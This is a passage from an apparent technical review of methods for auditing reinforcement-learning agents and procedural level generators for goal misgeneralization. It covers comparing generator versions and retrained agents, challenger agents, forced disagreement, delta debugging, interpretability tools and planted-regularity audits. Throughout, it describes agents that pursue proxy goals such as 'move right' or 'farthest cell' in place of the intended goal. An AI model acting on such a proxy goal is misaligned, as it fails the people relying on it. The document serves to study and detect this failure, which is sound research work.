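One environment, a double pendulum balanced on a cart, was an apparent exception because its chaotic motion magnified rounding errors. Thirteen pairs of releases differed by no more than a rounding error after the first step but ended up far apart. A team that pairs levels in a physics-based game could be misled in the same way, because the agent may succeed in one copy of a level and fail in the other only because of a rounding error. Delfosse and colleagues likewise warn that small implementation details can prevent an agent from transferring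 between two independently written versions of a game.

Maintained libraries may be unusually stable, and a generator under development presumably changes more often. But larger changes can make versions impossible to compare. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that between versions 1 and 2 of Meta-World, a set of robot tasks, the input tripled in size and the developers completely rewrote the rewards. An agent built for the old input can't run on the new version, and even if it could, the new rewards would make the scores incomparable.

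Comparing versions would have worked better with a smaller accidental change, such as a bug in Gym. According to *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), versions of Gym up to at least 0.15.4 wrongly set the contact-force inputs to zero when used with version 2.0 of the MuJoCo physics engine. The input format stayed the same, so an agent trained before the error could still run, and any drop in its score would have shown how much it depended on those forces.

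### Regularities that every version shares

Comparing versions can't reveal a regularity that is present in all of them. If the programmer in the maze example had written the code to open walls before placing the marker, the agent would have scored about 98% on version 2 and the team would have seen nothing unusual. Whether the test works may therefore depend on the order of two steps that the programmer thought were interchangeable.

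Reacher, a simulated robot arm included in the audit of releases, contains a defect of this kind. Its observations combine the arm's current angles with a fingertip position from slightly earlier in the same time step. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found the mismatch in both versions of Reacher and all six software configurations they installed, so no comparison between releases could have exposed it. They found it by checking the observations against the arm's known geometry. The error is tiny and harmless, but a hidden regularity could similarly persist through every release.

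Even comparing a game with a version rewritten from scratch may not reveal its unintended regularities. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents discover the same shortcuts in the original and rewritten versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist, as one would expect when a rewrite aims to reproduce the original's behaviour. *NAVIX* (2024) similarly offers a drop-in replacement for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, with matching environments, observations and rewards. A second version of a generator may therefore be easy to obtain, but the more faithful it is, the more of the original's regularities it will share.

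Early prototypes may be more useful because their programmers often made different choices. If the first draft of the maze generator put the marker in a random cell and someone later switched to the farthest one, running the current agent on that draft would expose the proxy goal. The team would need only the old code and a few dozen levels, as long as the agent could still read those levels.

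## Comparing agents that solve the same levels

Besides testing one agent on levels from different generator versions, a team can test different agents on the same levels. Suppose two agents each solve 98% of the generated mazes, but one walks to the farthest cell and the other follows the green marker. Any level on which they head for different places shows that the training levels didn't determine which goal an agent would learn.

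Comparing where two agents stop in the same level requires neither a solver nor a correct reward, because agents that stop in different cells disagree however the reward code scores them. The comparison doesn't show which agent is right, so a person has to look at the level and decide.

Two agents may choose different actions and still reach the same place, so it helps to compare where their choices lead. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses a procedure that runs agent A and checks at every step whether agent B would choose the same action. Where they differ, the procedure follows each agent separately for a set number of steps, records where each ends up, and then returns control to A. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), summaries of such disagreements helped people identify the better of two agents.

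On the maze generator's own levels, however, the disagreements would mislead the team. If the two agents get lost independently, exactly one of them fails on 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.9% of levels, or about 118 out of 3,000. The two goals call for the same behaviour on all of these levels (the distinguishing share α is zero), so every disagreement is due to a wrong turn. The team still needs edited levels, such as mazes with the marker in a random cell, where the second agent would reach the marker and the first would often walk past it.

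### Retraining with other random seeds

The simplest way to get a second agent is to repeat the training with a different random seed. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents this way and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They wanted to explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line, had chosen a yellow gem over a red line.

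The original test was flawed because the program shrank each image before the agent received it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version, with mazes of 5 by 5 cells, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This version also cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

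Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set both the network's starting values and the training levels. They then offered each agent two objects in 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of mazes counts as a full preference. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

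An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in both the red grid and the green grid, so an agent can solve every training level by relying on either one. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. One that relies on the green grid can detect both objects and presumably picks the one with the familiar shape. Few agents chose the red line, which the researchers attribute to an uneven mix of colours in the background textures. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar.

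To check this explanation, they gave 100 agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depended largely on which grid an agent happened to use.

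The explanation is incomplete. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could detect it in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them all to behave alike. But these agents also split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

For a team with one agent to audit, the question is how many retrained agents it needs. If a fraction q of training runs produces a different goal, the chance that at least one of k new agents has it is

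1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is one half, five new agents give a 97% chance. But some goals are much rarer. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, five agents give a chance of about 1%, and the team would need about 1,530 for a 95% chance. At 40 hours each, those agents would take seven years on one graphics processor.

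The choice of test levels matters just as much. Nearly all of the 100 agents behaved the same way when tested with a red line, but the same agents split when tested with a green one, and on ordinary levels with a yellow line they would all have looked the same. Ramanauskas and Şimşek knew that colour was the issue when they chose their test objects, so their study is better evidence that different seeds can produce different goals than that a comparison made without that knowledge would find them.

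Comparing several agents helps to separate goals from mistakes. If the agents differ because of mistakes, they should split into different groups from level to level, whereas agents that follow the same cue should keep ending up in the same group. A team could look for these stable groups without knowing what the cue is.

### Training a challenger on the agent's own records

Retraining a large agent may take weeks. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, avoid this with a tool called Delta. Delta first tests an agent for two hours, searching for failures such as falls and crashes, and records everything the agent does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these records using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without new attempts at the task.

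In the second phase, the program runs both agents from the same starting state and reports an issue if

R(challenger) > R(tested agent) + δ

where R is the total reward and δ is a margin that the user sets. It picks a promising earlier starting state, changes it slightly, tests both agents on the result, and repeats this for two hours. How promising a state is depends on a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × novelty + w₂ × exp(R(challenger) − R(tested agent)) + w₃ × (1 − overlap)

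Novelty measures how unfamiliar the situations in the run are compared with those in earlier tests. Overlap is the fraction of situations the tested agent meets that the challenger also meets. The search therefore favours starts that lead the two agents to behave differently, even if the challenger hasn't yet earned more.

He and colleagues compared three ways of training the challenger. BCQ, which restricts the challenger to actions similar to those in the records, worked best for finding issues. With it, Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per task, from about 106 in Cart Pole to 5,450 in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. That was on average 50.2% more than the best of three existing testing programs found with the same challenger as judge. Training the tested agents further on the runs that the challenger had won raised their average reward in all five tasks.

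All the experiments set δ to zero, so reaching a goal one step sooner was enough to count as an issue. Delta also counts each starting state separately, even when several issues have the same cause. When the researchers grouped the tested agent's behaviour in Mountain Car, its 3,752 issues fell into three or four patterns.

None of this tested hidden regularities, because the five tasks are standard control problems with no level generator, and only the starting state varies. In the farthest-cell maze, the records would show an agent walking to the farthest cell and finding the marker there. Like the original training, they would be consistent with both seeking the marker and seeking the farthest cell. The challenger might learn to follow the marker, or it might just as easily learn the same proxy goal.

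He and colleagues argue that a challenger's failure to win is evidence that the tested agent is close to optimal, but this doesn't follow if both agents pursue the same proxy goal. They acknowledge that Delta can miss problems in situations the records barely cover, and describe its counts as a lower bound.

Recording the agent on edited mazes might also help. In some runs the agent would end in the farthest cell with no reward, and in others it would happen to cross the marker and collect the reward. A challenger that learns from rewards could use this difference, but one that only imitates would copy the walk to the farthest cell. The reward code would then have to be correct for edited mazes, which isn't necessary for comparing end points.

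### When every agent takes the same shortcut

The main objection to comparing agents is that they may all have learned the same wrong thing. The clearest measurements of this problem come from image classifiers. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained groups of 100 classifiers on images in which several features predicted the answer equally well. In one set of drawn shapes, the features were colour, orientation, size and shape. They then tested each classifier on images in which the features were no longer correlated, to see which feature it relied on.

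All 100 classifiers followed colour. On one set of face photographs, all 100 followed ethnicity rather than age or gender, and on another, all 100 followed pale skin rather than face shape. Comparing these classifiers would have revealed nothing, even on images that broke the regularity. Finding no exceptions among 100 training runs suggests that fewer than about 3% of runs would produce one.

The seeds mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes probably because the red and green grids were about equally easy to use. Colour seems much easier to learn than orientation, so every classifier uses it. Retraining is most likely to fail when one cue is far easier to learn than the intended goal, as "run right" arguably is in CoinRun. Changing the network design may not help either, since agents with quite different architectures also failed in the mazes where one of Ruderman and colleagues' agents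 had failed.

### Forcing the agents to differ

Another approach is to make disagreement part of the training. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train several models that must agree on the training data and disagree on other data. In general form, the training minimizes

errors on the training data + weight × agreement on the unlabelled data

Unlabelled data come without correct answers. In reinforcement learning, they would be levels for which nobody supplies a reward.

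Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* how much depends on those extra data. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a classifier could use either the digit or the vehicle. The researchers varied the share of unlabelled images in which this pairing still held.

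Pagliardini and colleagues' method worked best when the share was zero, so that every unlabelled image contradicted the pairing. A second method, DivDis, requires only that the two models' answers be statistically independent, and it worked best when the share was one half. Away from its best value, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. As the share approached one, the accuracy of both fell to chance, because models that use different features then give the same answers on all the unlabelled images too. Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful gain from training more than two models.

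The same limitation appears in the best-known attempt to apply the idea to a level generator. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels of the game *CoinRun* in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. Their program, ACE, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. From the differences between the old and new images, it produced two guesses about what earned the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

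A person could then look at one typical image for each guess and choose between them. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with a randomly placed coin, using the chosen guess in place of a real reward. The researchers also tried a "prudent" agent that pursued both guesses without asking anyone. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
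| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent. That figure compares the agents' margins over random rightward moves, which were 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 points for the standard one. The ACE agent got the coin about 13 percentage points more often, but still missed it on more than a quarter of the levels.

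ACE did need levels in which someone had already broken the cue by moving the coin, though nobody told the program that the coin mattered. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that, according to Stuart Armstrong, his company, Aligned AI, had made good progress with half as many examples and was aiming for none. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm arrives at its two guesses, so outsiders can't easily check how well it would work with a less obvious cue.

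ACE usefully varies the guesses about the reward instead of the agents' actions. Two agents forced to act differently might just take different routes to the same cell. *AutoQD* (2025), a newer method that trains a population of agents with diverse behaviour, tests whether some of them can cope when the mass of a simulated body changes. Varied movement is valuable for that purpose, but agents that move differently may still have the same goal.

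To avoid needing specially collected data, Scimeca and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images, on the same images in which the features always went together. If they stopped its training early enough, it also produced combinations it had never been shown, such as a familiar shape in the wrong colour. They then trained classifiers to disagree about these generated images. The table gives the share of classifiers that still followed the easy cue, taking the lowest result from five ways of rewarding disagreement.

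| Images and easy cue | Ordinary training | Disagreement on real exceptions | Disagreement on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes, colour | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| Faces, ethnicity | 100% | 62% | 77% |
| Faces, pale skin | 100% | 86% | 91% |

Forcing disagreement thus produced some classifiers that avoided the shortcut, where ordinary training had produced none, but most still used it. An audit needs only one competent agent that behaves differently, so a few exceptions can be enough. But forcing disagreement can also reduce competence. With generated images, the setting that moved most classifiers away from pale skin lowered their average accuracy on ordinary images from 86% to 65%. An agent whose skill fell that much would disagree with the tested agent on many levels simply because it got lost.

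Of the three approaches, only forced disagreement directly addresses a shared shortcut, and its main difficulty is getting levels that break the regularity. For the maze, a partly trained generative model might place some markers away from the farthest cell, but it might also produce mazes that make no sense. An edit operator that moves the marker is more dependable, unless the generator's code then puts the marker back in the farthest cell, in which case forcing the agents to disagree achieves nothing.

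A team with suitable edits and a solver could already expose the farthest-cell agent by measuring its regret. Forcing a second agent to differ from the first is more useful when the game has no solver or when nobody trusts the reward on the edited levels.

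## From a failing level to a named cause

A single level on which an agent pursues the wrong thing is rarely enough to identify what the agent is pursuing. In CoinRun, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, which is also beside a tall wall, past every obstacle and as far as possible from the start. An agent that runs past a moved coin to the end of the level could be following any of these cues.

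Bayes' rule shows what kind of evidence would help. For two candidate goals, A and B,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)

If both goals predict the same path, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many such levels the team runs. The team can tell them apart only by running levels on which the two goals predict different behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues calculated probabilities of this kind in a 20-by-20 grid world where every accessible cell was a possible goal. They asked whether a path came from something heading for a goal or from fixed reactions to whatever lay directly ahead. The probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. They generated these paths by rule, without training an agent, and they point out that in larger games sensible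 starting odds are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The method also can't identify a goal that nobody included among the possibilities.

### Wall or right

Langosco and colleagues had two possible explanations for their CoinRun agent's behavior: it had learned to move right, or it had learned to move to the tall wall at the end of the level. Both predict the same behavior in the original game, because the wall blocks the way, so the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent that had learned to move to the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it, while an agent that had learned to move right should keep going.

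The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and carried on to the right.

The network had two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come, and they had learned different things. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the actor doesn't use them during play. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor then moved the agent away from that spot. The researchers also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

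So the actor's proxy goal was to move right and the critic's was to be at the wall, although both trained on the same levels. A team that examined only the critic would have named the wrong cause.

The experiment distinguishes between the two candidates it was designed to test, but it doesn't rule out others. The character always starts on the left, so an agent that had learned to "get away from the start" would also run through the wall. Starting the character in the middle of the level might distinguish that goal from "move right".

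### Shrinking the failing level

A full-size level contains many things unrelated to the failure, and removing them shortens the list of possible causes. Programmers do this with delta debugging. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* gives the basic procedure, which divides the failing input into parts and tests each part alone. If one part still causes the failure, the procedure continues with that part. Otherwise it leaves out one part at a time and tests what remains. If none of the remainders causes the failure either, it divides the input more finely. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

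Suppose a search has moved the marker in one of the farthest-cell team's mazes to a spot 10 steps from the start. The agent ignores it, walks 40 steps to a dead end and stands there until time runs out. The maze has 16 side passages besides the one that holds the marker, and the program can fill any of them with wall.

The team first has to define the failure carefully. It is better to define it as the agent stopping and staying in a cell without the marker, although the marker is within reach, than as the agent running out of time. With the time-based definition, the program may end up with a maze in which the agent is lost, which is a different problem.

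The program fills in eight passages, including the one where the agent had stopped. The agent then walks to a different dead end and stands there. This is evidence against any explanation tied to the original cell, such as "it goes to the bottom left corner". After three more halvings, one side passage remains, 14 steps long. When the program fills that in too, the agent goes to the marker, so the reduction is finished.

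When an agent chooses its moves partly at random, one run isn't enough to tell whether a smaller level still fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) addresses this problem for an elevator controller and a small wheeled robot. The basic version of its method runs each reduced test 30 times, then checks statistically that the failure is about as frequent as before and of the same kind. A faster version runs a reduced test once and repeats it only if the failure doesn't appear. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the reduction had removed parts that added random variation.

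Delta debugging doesn't require a theory of the cause, but someone has to specify which elements the program may remove. The program can also remove elements that would help distinguish one possible cause from another. In the reduced maze, the agent stops at a cell that is the farthest cell, the end of the longest corridor, and the end of the longer of two passages, so this maze can't show which of these matters.

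### Pairs of levels that differ in one respect

The next step is to restore the removed elements one at a time, using pairs of levels that differ in one property, as in an audit of named features. It helps to include a change that should make no difference. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) gives an example from Super Mario Bros. Removing a brick wall made the agent switch from a jump to the right to an accelerated jump to the right, while removing the ground behind Mario changed nothing. The second result makes it less likely that the agent switched merely because the picture was altered.

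For the maze, the team wants to distinguish "farthest cell" from "end of the longest corridor", where a corridor is a stretch of cells without a junction. It builds a level with the marker two steps from the start and two other passages. One is straight and 12 cells long, and the other is 16 cells long but winds back on itself, ending quite close to the start in straight-line distance.

In the second level, the team opens two one-cell-deep niches in the sides of the winding passage. The niches create junctions that divide the passage into short corridors, but its end is still 16 steps away. In the third level, the team also blocks the winding passage after eight cells.

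| Level | Farthest cell by steps | End of longest corridor | Farthest cell in a straight line | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain passages | Winding | Winding | Straight | Winding |
| Niches added | Winding | Straight | Straight | Winding |
| Winding passage also blocked | Straight | Straight | Straight | Straight |

Between the first two levels, only the longest corridor changes, and the agent's behavior doesn't change. Between the last two, the longest corridor stays the same but the farthest cell moves, and the agent moves with it. Of the three, only "farthest cell by steps" fits every row. The last row also rules out a simple preference for winding passages.

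These levels are much smaller than the mazes the agent trained on, so it might behave unusually in them. The team should repeat the comparison in full-size mazes, adding niches to the longest corridor without changing any distances.

### Predicting new levels and finding the code

The team chose its hypothesis to fit these results, so they can't count as an independent test. The team needs new levels and a prediction written down beforehand. The agent normally gets lost in about 2% of mazes. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should reach the farthest cell in about 196 of 200 new mazes where the marker is in a random cell and the longest corridor ends somewhere other than the farthest cell, leaving aside mazes where it meets the marker on the way. It should also collect only the markers that lie on its route.

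Brown and Young tested descriptions of their agents' goals in a similar way. They gave each of 24 coloured shapes a score and assumed that the chance of an agent choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between the two scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the agents had consistent preferences, but the researchers had to choose the colours and shapes first.

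Some goals are hard to state precisely enough to score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it difficult to define the proxy goal in Keys and Chests, so they instead counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The mouse could reach at most three chests, so if it carried more than three keys, it was probably collecting them for their own sake.

In the last step, the team returns to the generator. It measures the original 3,000 test levels and finds the marker in the farthest cell in all of them, but at the end of the longest corridor in only 2,100. It then finds the line of code that places the marker in the last cell the search reached. To check that this line is responsible, the team changes only that line, so that it picks a random cell. The old agent's success rate should drop sharply on the new levels, and a new agent trained on them should do well wherever the marker is.

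In CoinRun, the coin was always both on the right and near the wall, so measuring the levels would not have been enough to tell which rule the agent's actor followed. Tests on the agent showed which one it was, but they couldn't have identified the code that put the coin there.

### ReCCoVER

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) was an early attempt to automate part of this work. The method looks for situations in which an agent relies on a correlation that doesn't always hold. It first picks out critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is at least as high as in any state it could reach in one move. In each critical state, the method sets a single feature to a new value, which breaks that feature's usual connection with the others, and runs the agent for a few steps. It keeps only the changes that lead to situations the agent has rarely or never encountered.

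The agent might do badly because the changed situation is impossible. To check for this, the method trains a second network that can play with different sets of features hidden. If the original agent fails but the second network does much better with some feature hidden, the method identifies that feature as having misled the agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on two small games. In the first, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination that was closely correlated with a description of the passenger. They made an agent rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination, all at the moment the passenger should get out. In those four states, a version of the agent that ignored the description did much better.

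In the second game, the agent had learned to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of the two critical states, the one in which the light was red and the car in front drove on. After the agents were retrained, ReCCoVER flagged nothing in either game. But the traffic agent had retrained with a car that sometimes ran red lights, and seeing those exceptions may have helped it as much as the advice about features did.

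The method needs a list of features that the agent's input already represents separately, such as the colour of the light. Five features give 32 possible sets to show or hide, and six give 64. The researchers tried four of the 32 sets and three of the 64, choosing ones that let the agent learn at least part of the task. They also worked out by hand where in each game the flagged correlation did damage, and they describe the work as exploratory.

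ReCCoVER would probably miss the farthest-cell rule even if the marker's position were on its list. Moving the marker would make the agent fail, but the method then needs a version of the agent that succeeds because a misleading feature was hidden from it. Here that feature is the layout of the corridors, and an agent that can't see the corridors can't navigate. If the other versions had learned the same proxy goal, they would all fail too, and the method would treat the level as too hard.

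### Asking a language model for the difference

Newer systems use a language model to suggest what distinguishes failed levels from solved ones. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), a paper on navigation agents, the model receives a sample of successful and failed episodes, each described by the same basic measurements. It combines some of these measurements into a feature that might explain the failures. The system calculates this feature for all the test episodes and compares the agent's success rate at low and high values. It keeps the feature only if the gap is large enough and the feature adds something to those already found. Otherwise, it draws new episodes and prompts the model again.

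This check removes plausible explanations that don't fit the data, but it doesn't establish a cause. Suppose the farthest-cell team gives the model a mixture of generated mazes and mazes with randomly moved markers. If the measurements include the number of steps to the marker and to the farthest cell, the model could compare them and find that the agent nearly always succeeds when they are equal. Without those two numbers, it might propose "many side passages" instead. That explanation would probably pass the check too, because a randomly placed marker is more likely to be off the agent's route in a maze with many side passages. The team would then conclude that its agent has trouble with complicated mazes.

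*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) instead has a language model compare agents' runs. One of its prompts is for finding the earliest decision at which a successful and a failed run diverged. This needs no list of measurements, but it depends on the two runs differing. In a given maze, the farthest-cell agent makes the same moves wherever the marker is, until it happens to step on the marker. There is no wrong decision to find, but a person who noticed the identical moves would have good reason to suspect that the agent ignores the marker.

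### Reading the cue from the network

It would be simpler to look inside the agent and see what it responds to. This works best when the agent is a readable program. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains an agent as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on its input. In one small game, the goal was repeatedly in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had learned a route for that layout, not a general way to reach a goal, and tests with the goal and lava moved confirmed this. However, the reader must be able to understand the inputs, and a tree that compared path lengths through a maze would presumably be far too large to read.

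Ordinary networks are harder to interpret, and the tools for reading them can mislead. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the CoinRun experiments, describes using tools that others had developed for reading CoinRun agents. On the original levels, these tools appeared to show that the network valued the coin, and one internal feature seemed to detect coins. But when the researchers ran that same published agent on levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. A team that had relied on the tools before deployment would have been wrongly reassured.

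On the altered levels, the coin generally no longer appeared to have positive value, and several features responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco call the results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the tools, pointed out in a comment that the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, and that the coin feature might still have been there but too weak for the tools to select. The maps in the later paper were no more decisive, because they highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin and concerned the critic, which had learned a different proxy goal than the actor had.

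More recent work uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the agent's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. The hope is that each number will stand for one thing. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a list of concepts, but the numbers come without names. The version in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for a game-playing agent, must also predict the agent's preferences among its possible moves from these numbers, which favours keeping information that affects behaviour.

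In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) name a network's internal features by a fixed rule. Before looking at the network, they list concepts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active. It keeps the name only if, in new episodes, the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active.

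They also test whether the robot uses a feature by holding it at a high value while the robot moves. In OpenVLA, a widely studied robot controller, the robot moved as the feature's name predicted for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In a second controller, the arm moved along the predicted axis but in the opposite direction. Holding one feature high cut the share of steps in its named direction from 36% to 6%, while the share was 48% with random features, so the feature clearly did affect the movement.

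Explaining failures was harder, and the written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which didn't cover enough stages of the task. The list is an even bigger obstacle for a hidden regularity, since "farthest cell" would be on it only if someone already suspected the rule. A person might still notice an unnamed feature that was active at the farthest cell, but would have to look at a set of mazes and recognise what the active cells had in common.

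### Deciding whether a regularity is unintended

None of these methods can show whether a regularity is a mistake. In the traffic game, the agent went wrong at a red light because it relied on the movements of the car in front, but elsewhere it had to use them to avoid a collision. Only someone who knew the game's purpose could say which use was legitimate.

The maze team faces the same kind of decision about the farthest cell. Suppose the green marker stands for an exit, and the agent will guide people out of buildings. If the only exit in those buildings is always at the far end, the team might accept the rule and add it to the task description. If some buildings have a nearer exit, the agent will lead people past it, and the team will want to change the line of code that places the marker.

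## Measuring the methods with planted regularities

A team that has traced one failure to a line of code still doesn't know how many other regularities its methods missed. It can't count them in an ordinary generator, because nobody has a complete list of that generator's regularities. If someone plants a few on purpose, they know an audit should find at least those.

Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. knew which regularities they had planted when they chose their test levels. Measuring whether someone outside the project would find them takes two teams. The first plants the regularities and trains the agents, then gives the agents and generators to a team of auditors, who have a fixed budget and no hint of what to look for. The planting team also has to decide whether the auditors may read the generator's code, since the lines that create a planted regularity may look out of place.

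Some of the generators should contain nothing planted. Suppose two invented teams each audit 20 generators, half of them clean.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted regularities found, out of 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Clean generators with a false alarm, out of 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Episodes run per generator | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Team B raises an alarm on almost every generator, so its alarms mean little. It would look better if the test left out the clean generators. It also spends ten times as much. Ten planted regularities is a very small sample, so finding 7 of them is compatible with a true discovery rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

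The teams need a rule for what counts as a find. "The marker tends to be far away" is true of the farthest-cell maze but too vague to be useful. Under a stricter rule, the auditors would have to predict where the agent will go on new levels that break the regularity. These predictions also help in judging apparent false alarms, because a supposedly clean generator may have a natural regularity that the planting team never noticed. If the agent behaves as the auditors predict, they should get credit for the find.

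The number of exceptions to each planted regularity also matters. A method that groups failures might find a regularity when 1% of levels contradict it but miss the same one when none do, so the score should separate these cases.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The closest model for such a test comes from image classification. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations of a classifier's decisions help people discover a planted cue they don't know about. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and the researchers added it to the training images of one class.

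Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on it, so they measured this too. They took images that lacked the cue and that the classifier did not assign to the cue's class, and then added the cue:

score = share of these images that the classifier now assigns to the cue's class

A classifier that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue. One that scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as normal and served as a control. A test with agents could use the same check, with mazes where the marker is not in the farthest cell.

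The researchers tried three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps, like the importance maps for Pong, mark the pixels that mattered to a decision. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, for which the user supplies example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

When the researchers knew the cue and tested for it, all three families of methods could reveal the tag and the stripes, but blur was harder to detect. For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four mapping methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. They also produced false alarms, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 for the tag on normal classifiers, which ignored it.

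Concept activation detected a classifier's reliance on a planted regularity only when someone tested the matching concept. The scores for other concepts, such as the bones that a radiologist looks at, did not differ detectably between normal and reliant classifiers. An automatic variant, which cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

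Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge the dog classifiers. They told only one of two groups about possible cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Not told, normal classifier | Not told, reliant classifier | Told, normal classifier | Told, reliant classifier |
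|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the cue and used concept activation rejected the classifier that relied on it. The researchers conclude that the methods are ineffective when the cue is unknown.

Uninformed participants who saw explanations gave the reliant classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. Participants shown influential training images also gave the normal classifier a 3, so they may simply have become more doubtful in general. With the other two kinds of explanation, the reliant classifier scored one point below the normal one. That is a weak warning at best, and a rating of 3 is not enough to stop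 a release or identify the cue.

The participants had to judge from the explanations they were given. An auditing team could also paste a tag onto an image or run the classifier on new images, so the study is weaker evidence about audits that include experiments.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to how the earlier paper compared explanations. To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues had used images without it and measured how similar the explanations were between normal classifiers and classifiers that rely on it. They took high similarity to mean that the user had nothing to notice. Cardozo and colleagues computed this measure for an invented ideal method, whose maps clearly reveal the cue, and for maps of pure noise. The results were 0.991 and 0.996, so the measure barely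 separates a perfect method from a useless one and is not much help in judging real methods.

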